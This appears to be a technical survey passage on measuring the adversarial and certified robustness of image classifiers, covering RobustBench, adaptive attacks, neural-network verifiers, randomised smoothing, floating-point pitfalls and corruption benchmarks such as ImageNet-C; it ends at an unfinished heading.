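The public leaderboard *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In its best-known ranking, a white-box attacker may change each colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8/255. The organisers rerun the test themselves instead of copying the developers' figures. A new entry needs a public paper and the trained model, although the organisers may temporarily list an entry without the model as unverified.

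They exclude three kinds of defence for which they consider a standard test unreliable:

- Models whose gradient is generally zero, for example because they round the input to a few levels.
- Models that use randomness when classifying a picture.
- Models that run an optimisation procedure for each picture, which makes the gradient very expensive or difficult to compute.

The organisers acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard but consider reliable results more important than accepting every defence, so a defence's absence is not evidence that it lacks robustness.

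AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that follows the rules, so it prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks. This automates the earlier sanity check that a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. The organisers added the warning because of the k-winners-take-all network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once.

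The leaderboard has separate columns for accuracy under AutoAttack and best known accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted test. It ranks models by best known accuracy.

### The top of the leaderboard

In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The network that led in 2023, with 71.07%, had dropped to fourth.

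The second-placed entry was MeanSparse, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) designed to improve adversarially trained networks. It removes small variations in a network's internal values around their means, which weakens the effect of small changes to the input.

| Rank | Entry | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
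| 2 | MeanSparse added to the network above | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Leading entry of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 16 | Network with a neural differential equation | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 79 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to make the best network 1.57 points more robust. An adapted APGD attack that uses BPDA, the smooth substitute for step-like operations, lowered that network's accuracy to 73.10%, 0.61 points below its accuracy without MeanSparse. MeanSparse also appeared to raise the fourth-placed network's accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%. These figures are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, but they remove the evidence that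 it helps.

Readers of the leaderboard can disagree about which model is best, depending on which column they use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model because it uses only the AutoAttack column.

The top two models are also too close to rank with confidence. They differ by 0.61 points, and with 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 73% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. Testing both on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise if they tend to fail on the same ones, but the gap could still change with a new set of images.

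The best robust accuracy in the table is almost 30 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, but robust models still make more errors than ordinary models on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models had an average clean accuracy of 87.49%, 12 points below the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The second gap is a better estimate of how much robust training lowers clean accuracy, since the first also includes the effect of an older or weaker architecture.

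It is unclear whether any model could reach 100% accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues had a small group of people and the language model GPT-4 judge the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The judges' accuracy averaged 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the originals. The researchers classed 727 of the altered pictures as invalid, so a change of 8/255 does not always preserve the correct answer, although the threat model assumes that it does. They estimated that people would average about 90% under this attack, close to the limit predicted by their analysis of how robustness improves with more training.

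We can't add those 727 pictures to the network's score, because AutoAttack stops at the first perturbation that fools the network, and a different perturbation of the same picture might also fool it while leaving the object recognisable. The study was also small, so 90% is only a rough estimate of the limit.

### Why testers still need adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is easy to repeat, but developers can tailor a defence to it, deliberately or not. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence under test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the claimed figure. Almost all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new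 one.

In each layer of a network, the k-winners-take-all defence keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs survive, so the final scores change abruptly and the gradient at any one point is almost useless to an attacker. RobustBench's rules did not exclude the defence, because its gradient is non-zero and it uses no randomness. Using an attack adapted to the defence, Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%. They attacked a different network from the one on the leaderboard, so this figure is not directly comparable with 7.40%.

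The researchers generally used simpler attacks than the defences' developers had tried. They looked for the part of each defence that mattered most, attacked it with ordinary gradient methods where possible, and added complications only when those failed.

A common mistake was to maximise a loss that does not measure whether the attack succeeds. Suppose a defence has a classifier and a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, and the attack maximises the sum of its scores for fooling each. One picture scores 10 on the classifier and 0 on the detector, so the defence rejects it. Another scores 3 on each and gets past both. Even a perfect search would choose the first picture, because its total is 10 rather than 6, and the attack would be recorded as a failure however many steps or restarts were added.

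For defences with detectors, Tramèr and colleagues often used a different objective, altering the original picture until the network's internal values for it matched those for an ordinary picture of another class. If the match is close enough, a detector that relies on those values has little basis for telling the two pictures apart.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they tested. Their results are harder to reproduce than AutoAttack's, since a second team testing the same defence may not think of the same attack. They therefore released their code and described how they found each attack, including their initial hypotheses. They also contacted the defences' developers. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

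The reliance on human skill limits what the leaderboard can measure. A model's best known accuracy under attack depends partly on how many people have tried to break it, and a model that nobody has attacked individually has only its AutoAttack figure. *RobustBench* describes AutoAttack and attacks designed for individual models as complementary, and invites outside teams to submit better attacks.

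### Testing a defence that uses randomness

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to average the gradient over 20 runs at each point, much as the 2018 attacks on such defences had done. If the random errors are independent, this makes the error about 4.5 times smaller, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. They also modified Square Attack to keep a change to the input only if it helps on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops at or just beyond the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct answer.

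In all nine tests of randomised defences, the adapted suite gave lower accuracy than the developers had reported, and in seven the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One defence's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%, averaged over five runs.

RobustBench excludes randomised models, partly because averaging over runs is not always enough to evaluate them. Teams must also agree on what counts as robust. If a model misclassifies an altered picture in three runs out of ten, a team that averages over runs scores it 0.7 for that picture, while a team that counts any error as a failure scores it zero.

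### Testing the attacks

A failed attack may have a simple technical fault, and some of these faults leave traces that a program can detect. Pintor and colleagues presented six such checks in *Indicators of Attack Failure* at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. The checks look for the following signs:

- The gradient is zero or unavailable.
- The model's answer to the same input varies between runs.
- The search found a successful perturbation along the way but returned a later, unsuccessful one.
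- The loss was still improving when the search stopped.
- The attack fooled a substitute model but not the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

Each sign points to a different repair. If the search found a successful attack but did not keep it, the tester only has to make the program save the best result. Like the 2019 checklist, the six checks cannot prove that a model is robust.

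*Auto-ART* (2026) also runs automatic checks before the attack, looking for gradient masking and large differences between white-box and black-box results. It then attacks the model under several distance measures. Such checks depend on thresholds for what counts as suspicious, so teams need to use the same thresholds to get comparable results. The experiments use ten RobustBench models with listed accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%.

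*AttackBench* (2024) compares the attacks themselves. It runs each one against the same robust and ordinary models to find which attack produces the smallest successful perturbations with the fewest queries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that the benchmark gives every attack the same computing budget, counting both forward passes (which calculate the model's output) and backward passes (which calculate the gradient).

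Counting only steps would favour attacks that do more work per step. A 100-step APGD run needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while Square Attack's 5,000 queries need 5,000 forward passes and no backward ones. With a limit of 2,000 passes in total, a tester could run APGD ten times but would have to stop Square Attack after 2,000 queries.

AttackBench gives each attack a local optimality score for how close it comes to the smallest possible perturbations on one model, and a global score that averages the local scores over all the models. The true minimum is usually unknown, so testers can only compare an attack with the best perturbations found so far. The scores can help a tester choose a strong attack to start with, but a high average doesn't guarantee success against a particular defence, and a new defence may still need an attack designed for it.

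### The dispute over small changes

All these methods measure resistance to small changes in pixel values, which may have little to do with what real attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticise papers that present barely visible changes as a security problem without describing an attacker who would need to use them. They ask researchers either to set out a realistic threat model or to give some other reason for studying small changes. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker trying to evade malware detection, for instance, may only need to preserve what the program does, however large the change.

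Gilmer and colleagues also object to the measurement itself, because exact robust accuracy is too hard to calculate. One team can publish a high figure and another can refute it later, which leads to "cycles of falsification". The broken defences of 2018 and 2020 fit this description well.

Supporters of research on small input changes mostly accept that the problem is unrealistic. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow calls it the field's "drosophila", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He considers it irrelevant to most practical purposes but useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult. *RobustBench* likewise warns that a good score does not guarantee safety in use.

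The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether progress on the simple problem carries over to harder ones. The evidence is mixed. The organisers found that models with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on other versions of the CIFAR-10 test, and that adversarial training helps on average against common image corruptions. But in heavy simulated fog, an ordinary model classified 74.4% of 1,000 pictures correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

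The case for precision is stronger. Critics of MeanSparse could test its apparent gain because researchers had already agreed on the test images, the distance measure and the perturbation limit, although that agreement covers only this one problem.

The 2025 position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* points out that even the simpler problem, in which a distance measure defines the allowed changes to an input, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. It argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate because researchers no longer have a simple measure of this kind.

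## Certified robustness and how much it varies between training runs (2017 onwards)

Researchers prove lower bounds on robust accuracy in two ways. A verification program calculates what a network can output for every input within the allowed distance. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of the input and derives a guarantee from how often the network gives the same answer.

A certified robustness guarantee applies to one trained network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found that the number of images on which a verifier proves a network robust can vary widely between networks that differ only in their training seed. This casts doubt on published comparisons of training methods that use only one run of each.

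### Bounding a network's output

The simplest verification method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network's calculation with the lowest and highest values it could have. Suppose a picture has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.2. Then x₁ can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6. The network has two neurons, each with a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

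h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.35

A positive score means the correct class. The original picture scores 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.35 = 0.45.

Within the allowed changes, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.6. These ranges give a minimum score of 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.35 = −0.35, so the interval method can't prove that the score stays positive. But no allowed picture has this score, because h₁ is lowest when x₁ = 0.4 and h₂ is highest when x₁ = 0.8. The interval method treats the two neurons as independent, although they depend on the same pixels.

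Linear bound propagation keeps track of the pixels by writing each neuron's bounds as formulas in x₁ and x₂. Here h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, since that sum is never negative. The ReLU in h₂ bends at zero, so the verifier puts a straight line above it, h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Substituting both gives

score ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.5

At the lowest pixel values this is −0.05, which is much tighter but still negative.

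The verifier then splits the problem at the bend. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.25. The score is positive in both cases, so the verifier has proved that the picture is robust. If the constant were −0.5 instead of −0.35, the original picture would still score 0.3, but the allowed picture (0.6, 0.2) would score −0.1, and the verifier could return it as a counterexample to the claim.

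This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. Each neuron whose bend lies inside its range can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce over a billion cases. Verifiers therefore run with a time limit and return one of three answers: proved, refuted or timed out. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true claim given enough time.

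The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU), which can work on many cases at once. The α stands for the slopes of the lines below bent ReLUs. Each slope can be anything from 0 to 1, and the program adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. The β stands for extra variables that bring the condition of each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, into the bound calculation.

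### The verification competition and its timeouts

The Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each test instance consists of a network, a claim to check and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented computers of equal cost. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and zero for a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

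α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025 and came first again among 13 tools in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the main track it proved 1,982 claims and refuted 1,182, with one incorrect result. Other tools were less reliable: NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

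These counts may miss some errors. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers check it by running the network. If a tool wrongly reports a proof and no competitor finds a counterexample, the error goes unnoticed. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark that avoids this problem by turning 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, so the organisers can check a claimed proof directly. They eventually want every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

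Because of timeouts, certified accuracy depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as on the network. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks with a method designed to make them easier to certify, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a 1,000-second limit per picture. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, since the timed-out pictures may be robust. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

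| Pictures and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
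| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust. A faster verifier or a longer time limit could reverse the ranking without any change to either network.

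At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%, while the top network on RobustBench kept 73.71% accuracy under attack. A better verifier would not close this gap, because timeouts account for only 1.34 points. The gap comes mainly from training networks to have tight bounds, which leaves the certified network with 57.19% clean accuracy, against 93.68% for the leaderboard's top entry. A user must choose between a proven figure and a much higher one that a new attack might lower.

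### Randomised smoothing

Large networks are difficult to verify because the program has to bound every neuron. Randomised smoothing avoids this by using only the network's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies many such noisy copies and returns the most common class. If that class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no perturbation smaller than the following L2 distance can change the smoothed classifier's answer:

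radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A standard normal variable is below 1.28 about 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst network that fits the known probability. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all networks that give the top class to 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses most from this move is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ. Its probability for the top class falls to

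Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

With σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 lowers the linear classifier's probability from 90% to about 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, beyond which another class can become more likely. Every other network with the same starting probability p keeps at least as high a probability after the same move. Since the linear classifier fails just beyond 0.64, no proof that uses only p can certify a larger radius.

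Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound for its probability with 99.9% confidence, using a one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson interval.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

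If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the top class, the lower bound is about 0.90 and the radius about 0.64. Each picture's certificate is therefore statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On 10,000 pictures, that means up to ten wrong certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

### How the number of samples limits the radius

Even if all n copies get the same class, the tester cannot conclude that p is 1. The lower bound is then 0.001^(1/n), because a class with that probability would win all n times in 0.1% of experiments. The largest possible radius for σ = 0.5 is therefore:

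| Noisy copies, all in the same class | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Going from 100,000 to a million copies takes ten times as much computation and adds only 0.26 to the radius. A larger σ raises the limit on the radius for any number of copies, but it makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, with a different σ for each distance, certified accuracy was 49% at a distance of 0.5 and 12% at a distance of 3.0. The classifier used at 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 67%, and the one used at 3.0 had a clean accuracy of 44%.

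This limit can also expose mistakes in published results. Cohen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 19% at a distance of 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but the largest distance that can be certified with 100,000 copies at that σ is 1.91. Either they used more copies for that result or one of the entries is a misprint.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, so the evaluation covered only 500 pictures. Predicting a label from 100 noisy copies of a picture took only 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain more often with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius.

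Smoothing results are not directly comparable with those of the main RobustBench ranking, because the two use different measures of distance. The ranking allows each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture to change by up to 8/255. Changing all of them by that amount gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so a certificate for an L2 distance of 0.5 does not cover most of the changes the ranking allows.

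### Ten seeds, ten different results

Le and Cao studied how much certified robustness depends on chance in training. They trained ten small four-layer ResNets (a common type of image network) on MNIST, and ten more to recognise frost in pictures of Mars's surface. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random seed. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars pictures.

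They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test pictures for each network, with a limit of five minutes per picture at each value of ε, and recorded the share it proved robust. A picture counted if its predicted class provably stayed the same, even if that class was wrong. To test whether a seed that gave good results on some pictures also gave good results on others, they compared each network's result on the first 50 pictures with its result on the other 50. The last column gives the correlation between these halves across the ten networks.

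| Pictures | ε | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.416 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
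| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.455 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.576 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

The standard deviation of ordinary test accuracy was only 0.057 percentage points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars pictures. The best and worst MNIST networks differed by 83 percentage points in the share of pictures proved robust, although they were almost equally accurate. The accuracies were close partly because the experiment stopped training every network at the same accuracy.

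Le and Cao compared this variation with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness published between 2019 and 2026. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. All 11 gains are smaller than the largest standard deviation on either set of pictures. Because a standard deviation estimated from only ten seeds is uncertain, they also ran a chi-square test. The standard deviation of 11.8 on the Mars pictures was significantly larger than the second-largest gain, 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but not significantly larger than the largest, 9.85 points (p = 0.171).

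That comparison uses the largest of the six standard deviations for Mars. The other five are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the 11 papers reported gains larger than that. Even so, a standard deviation of six points makes a single comparison unreliable. If a method's results vary that much and are roughly normally distributed, two runs of it will differ by five points or more over half the time.

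The MNIST result is less extreme when expressed as a distance. Le and Cao chose values of ε where the mean share falls steeply, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the distance the networks can withstand, which is 14% of 0.007. The seeds differ moderately in robustness, but testing at one fixed ε turns this into a large difference in the score. Results at several values of ε would show both the moderate difference in robustness and the large difference in score.

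The networks had also received ordinary training, whereas the 11 papers study methods designed for robustness. A small, adversarially trained network in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was provably robust on 94.63% of MNIST pictures at ε = 0.1, about 14 times the distance in Le and Cao's main result. Results for networks trained for robustness may vary between seeds by a larger or smaller amount. Le and Cao tested only one small architecture and describe their work as preliminary. Their experiment counts timeouts as failures, so some of the variation may come from how easy each network is to verify.

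Le and Cao also warn against training many networks and keeping the one with the best certified result. This objection is sound when the claim is about a training method, because the best of ten runs is weak evidence about a typical run. The evidence is mixed on whether this selection helps a developer who needs one robust network. On MNIST, the best networks on one half of the pictures were almost always the best on the other half too. On Mars, the correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.311, but with ten networks its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79, and each half had only 50 pictures. A larger test could show whether the Mars networks really differ in robustness.

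### Rounding errors

Most verifiers prove a claim about the network as a function of real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after every step. The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven decimal digits. In this format, working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The order of additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many images the computer processes at once. A network can therefore give different scores on two machines, and a claim proved for real numbers may be false on both.

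Jia and Rinard used this to find counterexamples to a complete verifier called MIPVerify. They adjusted the brightness of pictures until the verifier could only just prove them robust, then searched for tiny changes that would fool the network through rounding. They tried 64 pictures with each of five ways of running the network on a CPU or GPU, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Success depended heavily on the software, with 32 counterexamples from a fast but less precise GPU method and eight from another GPU method. Because they had moved each picture to the edge of what the verifier could prove, these figures are not error rates for ordinary pictures.

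Someone who supplies the network can do more damage. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid small sums like the one above inside an MNIST network, whose results switched the network's behaviour. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a GPU, was 0.11% accurate when it classified one picture at a time and 98.11% when it classified ten together. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of the five altered networks. A buyer who verifies an untrusted network therefore needs a proof that covers the exact hardware and software it will run on.

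Rounding errors can also invalidate certificates from randomised smoothing. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built an example with a certified radius of 1.26 even though a successful perturbation existed at a distance of 0.8. Their corrected method is about as fast as the original and gave very similar certificates for the image classifiers they tested. This suggests that rounding rarely matters for smoothed classifiers unless they are designed to exploit it. For some other certificates, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) proposes interval arithmetic, which widens each bound enough to include the rounding error.

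Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs containing neural-network code. On average, 11% of the answers were correct, 3% were wrong and the rest inconclusive. The 3% does not apply to specialised programs such as α,β-CROWN, although Le and Cao cite it as an error rate for verification tools. Most of the 225 wrong answers were false alarms. Only ten declared an unsafe program safe, and all ten came from one tool.

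In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found that some counterexamples that fooled a network on one machine did not fool it on another with different hardware. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of results counted as incorrect from 55 to 437 for one tool and from 0 to 19 for another, and two tools swapped places in the ranking.

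In 2026, the organisers fixed the software versions for checking counterexamples and stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. If a counterexample misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the scoring repeatable but do not settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

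### Inputs and changes outside the proof

A robustness certificate for a test image does not cover new images. If about half of 100 test images are certified, that share has a margin of error of about ten percentage points as an estimate for similar images, and it may differ for images from another camera or place.

A user could run the verifier on each new picture as it arrives, if the delay is acceptable. This would prove only that the network's answer is stable, because the correct class of a new picture is unknown. The verifier could therefore issue a valid certificate for a wrong answer, such as "sand" for a picture of frost.

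The proof also doesn't cover larger changes, or changes such as rotation that change many pixel values by more than ε. Verifiers can handle some of these changes if someone describes them as a set of inputs, but the sets are often small. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movements of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another covers reworded sentences, which its developers convert into lists of numbers and enclose in the smallest possible box. A proof for the box covers every rewording they generated, but a user's own rewording may fall outside it.

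## Stress tests without an attacker (2019 onwards)

A stress test checks a model under conditions that are harsher than those of the ordinary test set, or simply different. In many stress tests, nobody is trying to make the model fail. The tester might blur pictures, take them with a new camera, use records from another hospital or reword sentences, and then count the errors.

These tests measure average performance over a chosen set of changes, while robust accuracy depends on the worst change that the threat model allows. The tester doesn't have to search for the worst change, so a weak attack can't inflate the result. Two teams that run the same trained model on the same altered pictures should get nearly the same score, but they may get very different scores if each team trains its own copy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility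 in Modern Machine Learning* that copies differing only in their random seed can score alike on the ordinary test and differently on a stress test.

### Fifteen image corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's standard test pictures:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
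- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, so there are 75 altered versions of every picture. Some corruptions are partly random, such as fog that differs from picture to picture, so teams should use the published files if they want identical tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because a network can learn to handle one kind of blur without getting better at handling others. They supply four more corruptions to use during development.

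The corruptions are not equally difficult. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, misclassifies 88.6% of pictures with Gaussian noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness, averaged over the five severities. The benchmark therefore divides a model's errors by AlexNet's. The corruption error for corruption c is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better.

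This division can change which of two models ranks higher. The table uses AlexNet's real error rates for two corruptions and invented error rates for models A and B.

| | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, error rate | 88.6% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Model A, error rate | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Model B, error rate | 52% | 36% | 44% |
| Model A, corruption error | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |
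| Model B, corruption error | 58.7% | 63.7% | 61.2% |

Model B makes fewer errors, but model A has the better mean corruption error. AlexNet does relatively well on brightness, so dividing by its error rate gives each brightness error 57% more weight than a noise error. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference model can be used, even one that is always wrong. With an always-wrong reference, the score would equal the plain average, and model B would have the better score. A user who knows how often each corruption occurs in practice could choose better weights than either method provides.

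Papers also report different quantities under the name ImageNet-C. *NoisyMix* (2022) gives the average accuracy over all corruptions and severities, where higher is better, without normalizing by AlexNet's error rates. Converting this average into an mCE requires the error rate for each corruption.

A model can also get a better mCE by being more accurate on clean pictures. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, misclassifies 23.9% of clean pictures and about 46.7% of JPEG-compressed ones. For AlexNet, the figures are 43.5% and 60.7%. Compression therefore adds 22.8 percentage points to ResNet-50's error rate and 17.2 to AlexNet's. The relative mCE compares these increases. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%, so it makes fewer errors than AlexNet but loses slightly more accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness in itself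 had barely changed between the two designs. However, a model that guesses at random would get a perfect relative mCE, because it has no accuracy to lose.

### Counting changed answers

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure consistency. It turns each picture into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of gradual change. In one sequence, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the model's answer changes. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 such pairs, so a model whose answer changes three times has a flip probability of 10%. Noise frames do not follow on from each other, so the tester compares each one with the clean picture.

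A model's flip rate is this probability divided by AlexNet's. When the size of the picture changes gradually, ResNet-18 changes its answer from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time and AlexNet does so 23.5% of the time, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 66%. Calculating the flip rate doesn't require correct labels, but a model that gives every frame the same label has a flip rate of zero, so the figure means little without the model's accuracy.

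Two measures of consistency can also disagree. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that batch normalisation, a common training technique, made a network called VGG-19 less stable. Their measure of how much the model's five highest-ranked classes change places did worsen, from 78.6% to 80.5% of AlexNet's, but the mean flip rate improved slightly, from 66.9% to 65.1%.

A defence that fails against attacks can still make a model more stable under ordinary changes. Other researchers had already bypassed adversarial logit pairing, but it reduced the average flip probability by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P.

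### CheckList's three types of test

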